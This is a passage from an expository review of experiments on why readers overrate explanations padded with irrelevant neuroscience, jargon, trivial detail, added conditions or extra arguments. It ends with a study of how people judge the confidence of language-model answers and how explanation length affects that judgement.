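To check whether some sentences were simply better than others, the researchers had 39 other students judge how suitable each sentence was for a textbook or academic publication. The hard-science sentences averaged 5.03 out of 7 and the neuroscience ones 4.57, which was not a significant difference. But these students saw the sentences without the findings, so they couldn't judge whether a sentence was relevant to the finding it was meant to explain. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues acknowledge that relevance could count as part of an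 argument's quality.

Weisberg and colleagues suggest almost the reverse explanation. Many people may be dualists without realizing it, thinking of the mind as separate from the brain. Evidence that a mental activity involves the brain would surprise and impress them. Headlines announcing that meditation "literally changes your brain" may work this way. According to a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, even a brief memory must change the brain unless some strict form of dualism is true.

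Dualists should like the added neuroscience more than other people do if its appeal comes from surprise, and less if it comes from the belief that the brain produces the mind. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues asked their students about dualism and found no relation, as Hook and Farah had found earlier in their work on brain images. This counts somewhat against both explanations, although a questionnaire may not detect beliefs that people hold only intuitively.

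### A liking for smaller parts

More broadly, people may like any explanation that refers to smaller components or more basic processes. Philosophers call such explanations reductive. These are often good, as when someone explains how a car works by describing its parts. Readers may therefore have learned to value the form and give credit for it even when the details explain nothing.

Hopkins and colleagues designed their experiment on six sciences to test this. They ranked the sciences from social science through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry to physics, and added irrelevant material to explanations in each science from the next one in that order. Explanations in biology, for example, were given some chemistry. Physics comes last, so its explanations were given references to smaller particles or more fundamental forces. Ammerman reports in an article for the University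 of Pennsylvania that the ranking was based on which fields cite each other most, though Hopkins also called it "partly intuitive".

The gain averaged 0.22 points but differed between the sciences. Adding neuroscience to psychology raised ratings by about 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.71. The gains in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience were smaller, and each fell just short of significance. The overall average implies that these four gains averaged about 0.28 points. In social science, explanations with added psychology were rated lower, averaging 0.90 compared with 1.13 for those without it.

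The four smaller gains support the reductive explanation, because a belief about the brain and the mind can't explain why readers would like irrelevant chemistry in an account of lizards. Psychology had the largest gain, but its confidence interval includes the average of the other four, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that the brain has a special appeal.

The finding that psychology doesn't improve a sociological explanation is harder to reconcile with a general preference for explanations that refer to smaller parts, because individual minds are the components of a society. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people dislike explanations at the level of the person. The participants also rated psychology well below neuroscience for rigour, difficulty and prestige. This low regard could explain both the sociology finding and why neuroscience improves a psychological explanation. But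 if a field's standing were the only factor, the hard-science sentences used by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues should have helped more than they did.

Those hard-science sentences don't rule out the reductive explanation. Readers may only like details from the next level down. For psychology that is neuroscience, while genetics and physics are further down. Hopkins and colleagues mention early results from another study that fit this idea. When people were asked which methods would help investigate a finding, they chose methods from its own field 46% of the time and from the next field down 37% of the time.

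A bigger problem is that the effect has not always replicated. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* reports three experiments that found no such effect, although their materials were similar, and in some cases identical, to those of Hopkins and colleagues. The paper suggests that the effect may be weaker than researchers had thought, or may be changing over time. These findings most weaken the claim that the effect extends across the sciences, because the separate results for physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience were already borderline. Replications give more support to the effect of neuroscience on explanations in psychology, although its size varies.

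### Assuming that a speaker has a reason

In all of these explanations, something about the added material attracts readers. Readers may instead be following a normal rule of conversation. People usually mention things because they are relevant, so a listener who hears about the frontal lobes can reasonably suppose that the speaker had a reason to mention them, and may credit the speaker with knowing an unstated connection.

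Leong and McKenzie tested this idea in two experiments in *Intentional Use of Logically Irrelevant Neuroscience Information*. In one, 305 people read bad explanations from a fictional speaker, some of which included irrelevant neuroscience or statistics. People thought the speaker was more confident when either was included. This shows that readers draw conclusions about the speaker from irrelevant information, and not only from neuroscience. It doesn't show that the speaker's apparent confidence is what raises ratings of the explanation.

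In the other experiment, every explanation contained neuroscience, and 216 people said whether they thought they should use it or ignore it when judging quality. Two-thirds (145 people) favoured using it, and they gave high ratings to both good and bad explanations. The 71 who favoured ignoring it rated the good explanations higher than the bad ones. Many people therefore use the neuroscience deliberately, rather than trying to ignore it and failing. But people chose their own approach, so those who favoured ignoring the neuroscience may already have been better at judging explanations.

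The conversational explanation fits several of the earlier results. Plain references to the brain should raise ratings as much as technical ones, because either suggests that the speaker knows of a connection. Neuroscience should raise them more than a remark about industrialization, because readers can more easily imagine how neuroscience might be relevant to a psychological finding. The explanation also fits the experts' dislike of irrelevant neuroscience, since experts can tell when there is no connection.

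The conversational explanation fits less well with the instructions participants received. Hopkins and colleagues, like Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, warned participants that the explanations varied in quality. People who know that some explanations are poor have less reason to assume that every sentence belongs there, yet ratings still rose. The conversational explanation also doesn't predict that adding psychology would lower ratings of social science explanations, unless readers thought the psychology was irrelevant.

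The evidence best supports an explanation that combines beliefs about the brain with the conversational rule. Readers expect added material to be relevant, and they believe this most readily when a sentence about the brain accompanies a claim about the mind. That expectation is reasonable in ordinary conversation, where speakers rarely add irrelevant facts on purpose. It becomes a mistake when it leads readers to overlook a visible flaw in the explanation, such as a reason that only repeats the finding.

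## When technical vocabulary helps and when it hurts

Mathematics can impress readers much as irrelevant neuroscience does. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees through an online marketplace and gave each the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence to one randomly chosen abstract. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects" with an equation whose symbols matched nothing in the abstract.

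Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. The meaningless equation raised their ratings by 4.7 points on average, but the gain depended on what they had studied:

| Field of degree | Raters | Gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

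The gains were statistically significant in the humanities and social science group and in the "other" group. The gain was at least as large among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

According to the added sentence, the researchers developed a model, so readers who couldn't judge the equation may have reasonably credited them with extra work. The sentence also made the abstract longer, and Eriksson didn't test adding a sentence without mathematics.

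Even one unfamiliar word can make an explanation more satisfying. In *The explanatory effect of a label*, Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) had 160 people each read one of four stories about odd behaviour. In one, Randy takes a painting from his office after a colleague jokingly tells him to. Half the readers learned that Randy has a tendency to imitate others and obey commands, while the other half learned that he has "Depathapy", followed by the same description. The made-up word added no information about Randy, yet explanations with the name averaged 4.40 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.40 without it.

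In a second experiment, with 160 other people, both versions said that the person had a condition defined by the tendency. The name still raised ratings, by 0.81 points. In a third, also with 160 people, both versions said that the condition causes the tendency, and the name no longer made a reliable difference. Giffin and colleagues conclude that readers take a name as a sign of an underlying cause, so it adds little once the text has mentioned one. Consistent with this, readers in the first experiment who saw the name were more inclined to think that everyone with the tendency shares a common cause, but no more inclined to think that experts recognise it as a disorder.

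### Texts full of technical terms

Technical language usually lowers the judged quality of a text when it makes the whole text hard to follow. In *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) gave lay readers short arguments for claims about medicine. One version of each argument contained many technical terms, and the other used familiar words instead. People who read the familiar version agreed more with the claim, trusted their own judgement of it more and felt less need to consult an expert. Psychologists call this the easiness effect.

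A later experiment shows how large the effect can be. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, selected 43 German students who firmly believed that humans are causing climate change. Each student read four texts of about 240 words. Two blamed human activity (methane emissions or deforestation), and two blamed natural causes (solar cycles or changes in the earth's orbit). The researchers always stated the claim itself plainly, and varied only the wording of the argument for it. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 7:

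| | Human cause, familiar words | Human cause, technical terms | Natural cause, familiar words | Natural cause, technical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before reading | 5.58 | 5.30 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
| Agreement after reading | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Trust in own judgement | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish to rely on an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

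When a text blamed human activity, technical terms lowered the author's credibility by about one and a half points and students' trust in their own judgement by about one point. The wording did not reliably change any ratings after reading when the text blamed natural causes. Scharrer and colleagues conclude that easy wording sways people only when a claim fits their beliefs, because a claim that contradicts their beliefs already makes them doubt their ability to judge.

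The agreement ratings support this conclusion less well than the other ratings do, because students' starting points differed slightly. For human causes, agreement rose by 0.05 points after the familiar version and fell by 0.51 after the technical one, a difference of 0.56. For natural causes, it rose by 0.53 after the familiar version and by 0.07 after the technical one, a difference of 0.46. Measured by change in agreement, the easiness effect was about as large for claims the students rejected as for claims they accepted. The researchers measured credibility, trust and the wish for an expert only after students had read the text, so changes in those ratings can't be calculated.

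Needlessly long words can also make an author seem less intelligent. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, replaced words in students' application essays with longer ones from a thesaurus, and readers became less willing to admit the applicants. A thesaurus often supplies a word that doesn't quite fit, so readers may have been reacting to poor word choice rather than length. But Oppenheimer also replaced the long words in a dissertation abstract with shorter ones, and readers then judged its author more intelligent.

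### Ease of reading as a mechanism

Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, describe two possible reasons for the easiness effect. Readers who follow a text easily may conclude that its subject is simple, and so think they can judge it for themselves. They may also mistake processing fluency, the feeling of ease that comes with an undemanding mental task, for familiarity with what the text says, and people are more inclined to believe what seems familiar.

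Oppenheimer's work provides some evidence that ease of reading affects how intelligent an author seems. In one experiment, a hard-to-read typeface made an author seem less intelligent, although the wording was the same and the typeface can't have changed how complicated the subject was. In another, the text was faint, apparently because the printer was low on toner, and the author did not seem less intelligent. Readers could see that the author hadn't caused the difficulty, and they seem to have allowed for it.

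The communication researcher Hillary Shulman had 650 adults read three paragraphs on scientific topics, half of them in versions with jargon. According to a report by We Rep STEM, explaining the terms didn't help, which suggests that the difficulty isn't only a matter of not knowing what the words mean. Shulman reportedly thinks readers take specialist words as a sign that a message isn't meant for them. That would be a social reason for disliking jargon, separate from the effort of reading it.

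### Adding jargon to good and bad explanations

Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, noticed that the experiments where jargon helped differed in three ways from those where it hurt. Where it helped, researchers had usually added it to poor explanations and asked how satisfying they were. Where it hurt, they had usually replaced ordinary words with it in fairly complete texts and asked how comprehensible those were. Cruz and Lombrozo varied all three factors in nine experiments with 6,698 people.

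One of their questions was why some sweets give off light when crushed. The plain circular explanation was only that crushing them can result in visible light. One version added jargon about colliding "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves". Another replaced ordinary words with these terms, which kept the length about the same. The complete explanation was that crushing hard sugar creates static electricity, whose discharge releases energy that the sweet absorbs and gives off again as light. A partial explanation included some of this mechanism.

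Each of the first three experiments tested one level of completeness and had about 730 participants. The table shows the effect of jargon on ratings, which used a seven-point scale. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Explanation | Satisfaction: jargon added | Satisfaction: jargon substituted | Comprehensibility: jargon added | Comprehensibility: jargon substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
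| Circular | +0.68* | +0.40* | −0.10 | −0.48* |
| Partial | −0.02 | −0.31* | −0.60* | −0.94* |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39* | −0.55* | −0.83* |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. Without jargon, circular explanations averaged about 2.8 for satisfaction and complete ones about 4.4. Adding jargon to the circular ones made up less than half of that difference.

Cruz and Lombrozo think that lay readers notice when an explanation has a gap and assume that any jargon in it fills the gap. In a further experiment, 1,014 people rated how many gaps each explanation had. Jargon made circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps and raised satisfaction with them by 0.80 points, but had no reliable effect on satisfaction with complete ones. Jargon made the source seem more expert for both kinds of explanation, so an impression of expertise can't explain why only the circular ones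 became more satisfying.

This gain may not be entirely unearned, because real jargon can give readers information. The jargon version of a circular answer to why scented candles cause bladder cancer named a process by which cells repair their DNA. A reader who recognised the term would have a clue to the mechanism. To address this, the researchers replaced real terms with invented ones, such as "dryholysis" for "hydrolysis". The invented jargon still made circular explanations more satisfying, but their analysis implies a gain of only about 0.4 points, roughly half the gain from real terms. The gain from invented jargon was about 0.3 when other participants each saw only one version of an explanation, presented as a social media post. Some of the larger gain from real jargon may therefore come from the information it gives, although the comparison is between separate experiments.

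### What else could explain the conflict

Whether technical language seems to fill a gap explains much of the disagreement between the two groups of experiments. A made-up diagnosis helps an explanation that gives no cause, and technical terms harm a medical argument that already sets out its reasons. But this doesn't easily explain Eriksson's result, because those abstracts were already complete summaries of good research. It also doesn't explain why irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of good explanations as much as it did those of circular ones in the experiment by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues. In both cases the added sentence made a new claim, about a model or the brain. Jargon that only renames what is already in the text gives readers less reason to think they are learning more. That would also fit the 2015 experiment in which technical terms for the brain did no better than plain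 ones, but no experiment has directly compared a new technical claim with a technical rewording.

Jargon might help up to some amount and then start to hurt. Cruz and Lombrozo's results partly support this, because explanations were more satisfying when jargon was added to the plain words than when it replaced them, whatever the quality of the explanation. The longer text may have contributed to that advantage. Their experiments also did not vary the number of terms on its own, so the existence of such a threshold is still a conjecture.

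*Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries* (Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of looking scientific from the effect of being hard to read. In the study, 1,467 lay readers each read four short research summaries whose scientific style and difficulty varied independently. A more scientific style made both the text and its author seem more trustworthy. Difficulty didn't affect trustworthiness, and the benefit of a scientific style didn't depend on how difficult the summary was. An earlier experiment described by Salzmann and colleagues found a similar benefit from features such as references and details of methods.

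This result seriously challenges the easiness effect, since the study had more than 30 times as many participants as the climate experiment. The two results may be compatible if the study's difficult summaries weren't very difficult. Pilot readers for the climate experiment found its technical versions much harder, by 1.6 to 2.7 standard deviations. But nobody has tested whether the easiness effect appears only above some level of difficulty.

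The question experimenters ask also matters. Cruz and Lombrozo's participants rated the same circular explanations as more satisfying but less comprehensible when jargon replaced ordinary words. The evidence that satisfaction and belief can also diverge is less direct. Tabacchi and Cardaci (2016) asked people which of two explanations was correct, not how satisfying each was, and found no advantage for irrelevant neuroscience. That result could be due to the question or to other differences between their experiment and earlier ones.

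Jargon lowered the author's credibility in the climate experiment but made the source seem more expert to Cruz and Lombrozo's participants, so a simple division between ratings of quality and agreement with claims can't explain its effects. Perhaps readers can think that a writer knows a subject well and still distrust them for being obscure.

Prior beliefs are unlikely to be the main reason for the conflict, because researchers on both sides often chose unfamiliar or fictitious topics that readers would have had few beliefs about. Beliefs may still change how people respond to plain language. In an experiment by Goldberg and Carmichael, described by Scharrer and colleagues, simple wording raised people's ratings of policies they favoured and lowered their ratings of policies they opposed. But the simple wording may also have made it easier to tell which side a policy was on.

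Eriksson's results and the neuroscience experts' ratings suggest that raters' knowledge partly explains who is impressed, although groups with different training may also differ in other ways. But raters' knowledge can't explain why lay readers like jargon in some experiments and dislike it in others.

### When plain wording misleads

Readers have some reason to be more confident when they judge a plainly worded text, because it is easier to follow and they can look for missing steps in the argument. But a reader can understand a 240-word argument about the earth's orbit without knowing whether the orbit has changed as described, or whether the writer has left out better evidence for another cause.

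In the climate experiment, for example, students began by rejecting claims that natural causes are mainly responsible for current climate change, which contradict the scientific consensus. Their average agreement rose by about half a point after they read an argument in familiar words, but hardly changed after the technical version. The researchers didn't test that rise separately, and most students still disagreed with the claims, but the jargon seems to have made a misleading argument slightly less persuasive.

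A study by Scharrer and colleagues of 73 Germans of varied education, described by Fradera for the British Psychological Society, suggests that accessible everyday science reporting can also discourage readers from consulting experts. In experiments reviewed by Salzmann and colleagues, plain wording still made claims more persuasive when the source was clearly not credible, or when a label warned that fact-checkers disputed the text. The warnings made people more sceptical but didn't remove the advantage of plain wording.

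Salzmann and colleagues tried to reduce the easiness effect by teaching people about it. They made animated videos of four psychology studies, using either the scientific abstract or a plain-language summary as the script, and showed them to 179 students who weren't studying psychology. Students found the plain versions, which were also slightly longer, more credible and felt more confident that they could evaluate the research after watching them. The extra length may have contributed. Some students first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video that explained the effect and how to resist it, but this made no difference to their ratings.

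Jargon's one advantage here is that it can remind people how little they know. In several of Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, it made participants more inclined to seek an expert's advice, even though it could also make a circular explanation more satisfying. Participants may have taken the unfamiliar terms as a sign that somebody else understood the subject. That is sensible if the terms are genuine, but an invented word can produce the same satisfaction with no expert knowledge behind it.

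Jargon can also mislead people about how well they could explain something themselves. In another of the experiments, 512 people read circular explanations with and without jargon, and predicted how well others would rate their own explanation of the same thing. They expected higher ratings after reading jargon. In a subsample examined more closely, only 22% of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any. Other people rated the rest no better, on average, than explanations written after reading the plain version.

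Writing an explanation made participants more critical of the one they had read. Before they wrote one, circular explanations with jargon were rated about 1.1 points more satisfying than plain ones. Afterwards the difference was about 0.5 points.

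## Minor details and the number of arguments

A witness to a shop robbery might mention the brand of drink a customer was carrying. The brand doesn't help identify the robber, but a juror may think that anyone who noticed it must have been watching closely. In *Trivial Persuasion in the Courtroom* (1989), Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus had mock jurors read eyewitness testimony with or without such trivial details. The jurors were more inclined to convict when the prosecution's witness included them. They also judged that witness to be more credible and to have a better memory of the culprit.

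In an earlier paper, *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, Bell and Loftus (1988) describe an experiment on a civil case in which a car had hit a pedestrian and the two sides gave conflicting accounts. How detailed each side's testimony was compared with the other's influenced both whom the jurors believed and how they divided the blame.

Later results are less consistent. Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* cites four studies by Bell and Jones (1994) in which minor details had no significant effect on how honest a witness seemed. Jurors could still think that a detailed witness remembers more, even if they don't think the witness is more honest.

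The jurors' inference about memory may be wrong. Psychology and Society also cites an experiment by Wells and Leippe (1981), in which people who correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately than people who made a mistake. One plausible reason is that a witness looking at the goods on the counter is not looking at the robber's face. If so, trivial detail has negative cue validity for identification, because it appears more often in bad testimony than in good. But Wells and Leippe measured how accurate the details were, while a juror usually knows only how many the witness offers. Detail can also be useful evidence on other questions, such as whether the witness was in the shop, where a detail that the till receipts confirm is strong evidence.

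### Why a stated cause makes an outcome seem likelier

Each added detail is also one more thing that could be false. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, studied what happens when people overlook this. By the conjunction rule of probability, two things can't be more likely to be true together than either one is alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

In April 1982 the researchers asked 245 Canadian students to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Some students judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and others judged the chance of a California earthquake causing a flood that deadly. In July they gave similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Each person saw only one version of a question. The table gives geometric means, which very high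 guesses affect less than they affect ordinary averages.

| Outcome | Estimate for the outcome alone | Added cause | Estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood drowning more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | California earthquake | 3.1% |
| Suspension of US–Soviet diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| 30% drop in US oil consumption | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

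All three pairs break the rule. A hurricane or a dam failure could also cause a deadly flood, so the estimate for a deadly flood from any cause should have been higher than the estimate for one caused by an earthquake.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that the chance of an invasion of Poland is 2%, and that the superpowers would suspend relations in 20% of cases if it happened and in 0.1% of cases if it didn't. Then:

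- invasion and suspension: 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.4%
- suspension without an invasion: 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.1%
- suspension for any reason: about 0.5%

A forecaster who reads only about a suspension may not think of Poland, and may answer 0.1%. Another who also reads about the invasion can see how it would lead to a suspension, and may answer 0.4%. These answers are close to the real averages, but in this example the second is correct and the first is much too low. The added detail reminded the second forecaster of an important possible cause.

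Tversky and Kahneman suggest instead that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened (20% in this example), and that this raises their estimate of the chance that both events happen. If so, the estimate that includes the cause is too high. The averages show that the two groups' estimates are inconsistent, but not which group was further from the truth.

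Some of the researchers' own observations fit the idea that an added detail works as a reminder. They found that a cause or motive tends to raise an estimate when it is plausible, fairly likely and not obvious. They also suspect that rising oil prices made less difference than the invasion because a large drop in oil consumption already brings prices to mind.

A stated motive can have the same effect on judgements about a crime. The researchers described a secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, now under police investigation, and had 171 students rank four possible findings by probability. For half of the students, one finding was that the man had killed an employee. For the other half, it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. Only 23% of the first group ranked the killing as more probable than the man being a drug addict, compared with 50% of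 the second group. Yet the motive rules out killings in self-defence or for revenge. A lawyer who guesses at a motive may therefore make a case more convincing while making the full story less likely to be true.

The conjunction rule doesn't settle whether the jurors in the robbery case were wrong. The rule applies to two claims judged on the same evidence, but the jurors were comparing witnesses who had said different things, and what a witness chooses to mention is evidence about that witness. A witness who gives a detailed account can be more likely to be right about the main point, even if the account is less likely to be right in every detail.

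### Whether people misread the question

The main objection to these experiments is that people may have answered a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask. This applies most clearly to the best-known problem in the 1983 paper, which describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about discrimination. When 142 students were asked which statement was more probable, 85% chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller". Someone who sees the two statements side by side may reasonably take the shorter one to mean that Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist, and on that reading the popular answer doesn't violate the rules of probability.

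Dulany and Hilton (1991), in *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, argue that choosing the longer statement is a fallacy only if people take the shorter one to cover all bank tellers, feminist or not. They reused four of the 1983 problems and either asked people how they had understood the shorter statement or steered them towards a particular reading.

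Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated the objection and tested it in several ways. When 119 students rated each statement separately on a nine-point scale, 82% still rated the longer one higher. They then changed the shorter statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement. The share fell to 57% of 75 students, so misreading may explain part of the result, but a majority still made the error.

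Doctors made the same error on a question that was hard to misread. The researchers gave 103 internists several similar problems, including one that asked them to rank symptoms by how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have them. Partial paralysis is unusual in such a patient, while shortness of breath is typical. On average, 91% of the doctors ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. Of the 62 asked how they had understood a single symptom, 60 said they took it to be one of the patient's symptoms, not the only one.

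One betting problem used color sequences instead of verbal descriptions. Students could win $25 if the sequence they picked turned up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could never appear without the shorter one appearing too. The extra green made the longer sequence look more typical of a mostly green die, and 65% of the 125 students playing for real money chose it.

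The objection doesn't apply to the forecasts of floods and wars either, but for a different reason. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one version, so nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension but no invasion".

Fewer people make this error when a question asks for a number of people instead of a percentage. In a problem about a health survey, 65% of 147 students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When the question asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% of 117 students made the error. Among 360 students who also had to estimate the number of men over 55 first, 11% made it. Thinking about a definite number of people seems to make it easier to see that one group contains the other.

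People may also be judging how useful a statement is. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% is more informative than one of 3% to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. Tversky and Kahneman accept that calling Linda a feminist bank teller could be the better answer to a question about what she is doing these days. One student, after accepting the rule, told them, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." But they doubt that usefulness explains the fallacy, because people also make the error in numerical estimates and bets. Usefulness does matter for ratings of quality. A reader can reasonably prefer a detailed answer because it would be more useful if true, but is wrong to think that the details make the whole answer more likely to be true.

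### Many arguments or good ones

Unlike an extra condition, an extra argument can support the conclusion independently. If one argument fails, the others may still hold, so a reader can sensibly become more confident as sound arguments accumulate. Counting arguments without judging whether they are sound is a much cruder way to decide how confident to be.

In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested when people do this. According to the Japanese summary *petty cacioppo 特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう* (2016), they gave 168 students a message in favour of making everyone at their university pass an exam before graduating. The message contained either three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak. Some students read that the exam would start the following year, which gave them a personal stake, and others read that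 it would start in ten years. All the students then rated the proposal on nine-point scales, such as from good to bad.

Among students with little at stake, nine arguments were more persuasive than three, and the quality of the arguments made no reliable difference. Students with a personal stake responded to quality instead, so more arguments persuaded them more when the arguments were strong and less when they were weak. These students seem to have read the additional arguments and reacted to their content, but the opposite effects largely cancel out in an average, so the number of arguments "didn't matter" for this group overall.

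This picture of interested readers is more favourable than the experiment can fully support. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) objects that Petty and Cacioppo defined a strong argument by the thoughts it prompted in readers. Strong arguments were therefore those that people found convincing when they considered them, and the experiment can't show whether they would recognise sound reasoning. The paper also argues that the strong and weak arguments differed in how desirable the promised consequences were, not in how likely they were to follow.

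Other experiments make the effect of a personal stake less clear. In Chaiken (1980), six arguments persuaded highly involved people more than two did, but the number made no such difference to less involved people. The result for highly involved people fits Petty and Cacioppo's if the six arguments were good. The result for less involved people fits only if they had another easy cue to go by, such as who was speaking. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* reports a comparison of three arguments with nine, in which some students got a real stake by voting on the questions in their own final exam. The arguments were of moderate quality, and their number had no significant overall effect.

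Knowledge matters as well as motivation. In the 1985 experiment by Wood and colleagues, every message, long or short, had three arguments. Students who could recall little about the environment agreed with the speaker more after the long version of the weak arguments, averaging 5.86 out of 15, than after either version of the strong ones. The best-informed students averaged about 2.8 after weak arguments and 4.0 after strong ones, whatever the length. Each average comes from only 8 to 14 students, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the less informed students showed no sign of preferring the strong arguments.

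*The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* reports two experiments in which a personal stake made people respond more to the strength of the arguments, but only if they knew little about the topic. This suggests that lay readers can sometimes judge content when they have a reason to make the effort, at least if the arguments are simple enough to judge without special knowledge.

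Adding weak arguments to a strong one can also make the overall case less persuasive. If readers add up the value of the arguments, a strong argument worth 8 points and a weak one worth 2 are together worth 10. If readers take an average, the pair is worth only 5, which is less than the strong argument alone. In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch compare these two possibilities in four experiments on political and health topics and conclude that weak arguments can undermine strong ones.

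### Satisfying experts and guilty verdicts

Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, used mock jurors to study whether a satisfying explanation is associated with a verdict that follows the expert's evidence. Mock jurors, like real ones, usually lack the knowledge to check a scientific expert. But their verdicts have no real consequences, so they may rely on easy cues more than real jurors would.

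The case drew on the real murder of a student in the 1980s, for which prosecutors charged a highway patrol officer. Participants read summaries of testimony from eleven witnesses, then a transcript in which an expert explained that DNA on the victim's car door came from the defendant. They gave a verdict and rated how satisfying the explanation was from 1 to 7. Each additional point of satisfaction was associated with 1.88 times the odds of a guilty verdict in the first study, which had 464 participants, and 1.53 times the odds in the second, which had 651. If 50% of the people who gave one rating voted guilty, the corresponding share among people who rated the explanation one point higher would be about 65% in the first study and 60% in the second.

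The expert's credentials mattered less to the verdict. An expert with a doctorate seemed more knowledgeable than one with a bachelor's degree, but the degree didn't reliably change verdicts in either study. Guilty verdicts were more common in the first study when the expert had personally handled the DNA sample, but this made no difference in the second.

These two studies can't show that satisfaction changes verdicts, because everyone read essentially the same explanation and the differences in satisfaction came from the jurors themselves. Participants also gave their verdicts before they rated the explanation, so those who had just voted guilty had a reason to approve of the evidence that supported their verdict. Such ratings can also shift easily for reasons outside the explanation. In the second study, people found the same words more satisfying from a man with a doctorate than from a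 man with a bachelor's degree.

The third study, with the remaining 738 participants, came closer to testing cause and effect because Gittings and colleagues varied how confident, clear and fluent the expert was while keeping the expert's conclusion the same. Across all three studies, satisfaction was the only consistent predictor of how expert the witness seemed and, through that, of the verdict. Better delivery is still informative, because a clear explanation is easier to check and an expert's confidence may reflect the strength of the evidence.

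None of the three studies tested irrelevant detail or neuroscience, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how such material could affect verdicts. In the first two studies, each additional point of satisfaction was associated with 1.53 or 1.88 times the odds of a guilty verdict. If the 0.40-point gain that Michael and colleagues found for irrelevant neuroscience affected verdicts that strongly, it would multiply the odds by about 1.2 to 1.3 (1.53^0.4 to 1.88^0.4), moving an evenly split group from 50% to about 54–56% guilty. The true effect is probably smaller, because some jurors must have approved of the explanation only after deciding to convict.

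## Explanation length and confidence in a chatbot's answer

Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often has to decide whether to believe the reply from its wording alone. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people judge answers this way and whether longer explanations make them more confident. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in January 2025.

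Two language models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on ten subjects, including high school physics and world history. A third, GPT-4o mini (which the paper calls GPT-4o), gave short answers to 336 trivia questions. All three models are now well out of date, but their age matters more for their accuracy than for how readers respond to length.

The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States. Each person saw 40 questions with one model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. In one experiment, 122 people read the explanations the models wrote by default. In the other, 179 read explanations that varied in certainty and length.

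To vary certainty, the researchers instructed the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. To vary length, they either set no limit or asked for as few words as possible. They also made a version that gave no reasons, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." The median lengths in words were:

| Model | Long | Short | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 115 | 34 | 9 |
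| PaLM 2 | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95 | 24 | 9 |

Different people saw the same question and answer with explanations in different styles, and each style appeared about equally often. Long explanations were therefore no more likely than short ones to accompany a right answer, so length had no cue validity in this experiment.

### Measuring the two gaps

A language model produces probabilities as well as text, and the researchers used these probabilities, which participants never saw, to measure the model's confidence. For the multiple-choice questions, they used the probability that the model assigned to its chosen letter. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

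The calibration gap is the difference between users' confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence in them. Steyvers and colleagues measure it by comparing how far each departs from the model's actual accuracy. They sort the answers into bands of similar confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

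calibration error = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

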